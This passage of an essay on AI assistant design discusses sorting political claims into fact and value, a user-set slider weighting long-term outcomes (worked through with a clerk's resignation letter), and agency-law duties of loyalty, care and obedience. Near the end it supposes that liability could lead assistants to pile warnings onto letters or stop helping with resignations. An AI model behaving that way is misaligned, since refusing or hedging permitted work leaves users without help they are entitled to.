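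Sorting individual claims instead of whole topics helps, because a dispute like the one over fluoride contains both kinds of question. Some claims are still hard to sort. Calling a dose of fluoride "safe", for example, is partly a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and reasonable people accept different amounts.

When it is unclear whether a claim is a matter of fact or of value, the model should give the evidence and leave the conclusion to the user, because treating a value as a fact takes a decision away from her without telling her. Treating a fact as a value also does harm, since a parent may conclude that the benefits of a vaccine are a matter of taste. Developers could at least publish a dated list of the political claims they treat as settled, with their reasons, so that outsiders could dispute it. Auditors could then test models against the list, as *SpecEval* did with other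 rules.

### A visible weight on the future

In the policy-vote experiment, the researchers chose how much the trustee cared about later years. A developer could give users that control, perhaps as a slider running from "now" to "later". Let w be the weight on the long term, and suppose that the model scores the clerk's two options. Sending the angry letter tonight gets 80 for the short term and 40 for the long term, and sending a civil one after the award is paid gets 45 and 65. The totals are:

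tonight: 80(1 − w) + 40w = 80 − 40w

after the award: 45(1 − w) + 65w = 45 + 20w

At w = 0.3, acting tonight scores 68 and waiting scores 51, so the model writes the angry letter. At w = 0.8, waiting scores 61 and acting tonight scores 48, so the model recommends the civil letter and says that his setting is the reason. The recommendation changes at about w = 0.58. Telling him this might be more useful than the recommendation itself, because it shows how much he would have to care about the future before waiting made sense.

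The slider makes one assumption visible but leaves larger ones hidden. If the model had scored tonight's letter 50 for the long term instead of 40, the recommendation would change at a setting of 0.70. A clerk who had set the slider to 0.65 would get opposite advice depending on a ten-point difference in a guess he never sees. In other cases the setting would make no difference. Margaret's trustee would vote for the government pension wherever she set the slider, and she might reasonably feel that she had been given a control that does nothing.

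The clerk's setting also depends on when he chooses it, since he will care less about March on a Sunday night than on a Wednesday. Changes could take effect the next day, for the same reason as the earlier one-night delay.

### Duties from agency law

In common-law countries, an agent, such as a broker or a lawyer, acts with the authority of another person, the principal, and generally owes that person three duties. The agent must put the principal's interests ahead of its own and anyone else's in the matter (loyalty), use reasonable skill and diligence (care), and follow lawful instructions (obedience). Together these duties describe a mixed role, in which the principal decides what the job is and the agent uses judgement about how to do it.

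An assistant that met these duties would ignore the council's interest in keeping an experienced clerk and the developer's interest in a longer conversation. It would read the contract the clerk had supplied and tell him about the award and the notice period. Then it would write the letter, and send it if he asked. The reply would be much like the one under advice followed by obedience, but a mistake would have different consequences, because if the assistant overlooked the award in his contract, the clerk could claim that someone owed him £14,000.

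It is less clear who would owe these duties. A model can't own money or appear in court, so the duties would have to fall on the developer, the company that built the product, or both. The duty of loyalty is even harder to apply to language models. OpenAI ranks its own instructions and the product company's above the user's, and it acknowledges in its 2025 rules that users may not know those instructions exist and may have different goals from the company that wrote them. A human agent who secretly took orders from a third party in the same matter would normally breach this duty. A law that imposed undivided loyalty would therefore require developers to change the ranking, or at least to disclose any instruction that works against the user.

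Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, apply a related idea to dealings with outsiders. They argue that when a person authorises an AI agent to use a website for her, the agent only exercises a right she already has. The website should therefore let the agent in by default, and the agent should declare its purpose and on whose authority it acts. American courts have not settled the point. In Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, Pattison and colleagues see a standard forming that requires an agent to have the platform's permission as well as the user's. Under that standard, the council could block even a loyal assistant from filing the clerk's resignation on its staff website.

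Pattison and colleagues hope for agents that serve the goals users endorse on reflection. This raises again the question that the duties seemed to settle, because the clerk's instruction on Sunday night may differ from the goal he would endorse on reflection, and a duty of obedience covers only the instruction. Liability could also make models worse, because a company that might have to pay for every overlooked clause has a reason to attach ten warnings to each letter or stop helping with resignations.
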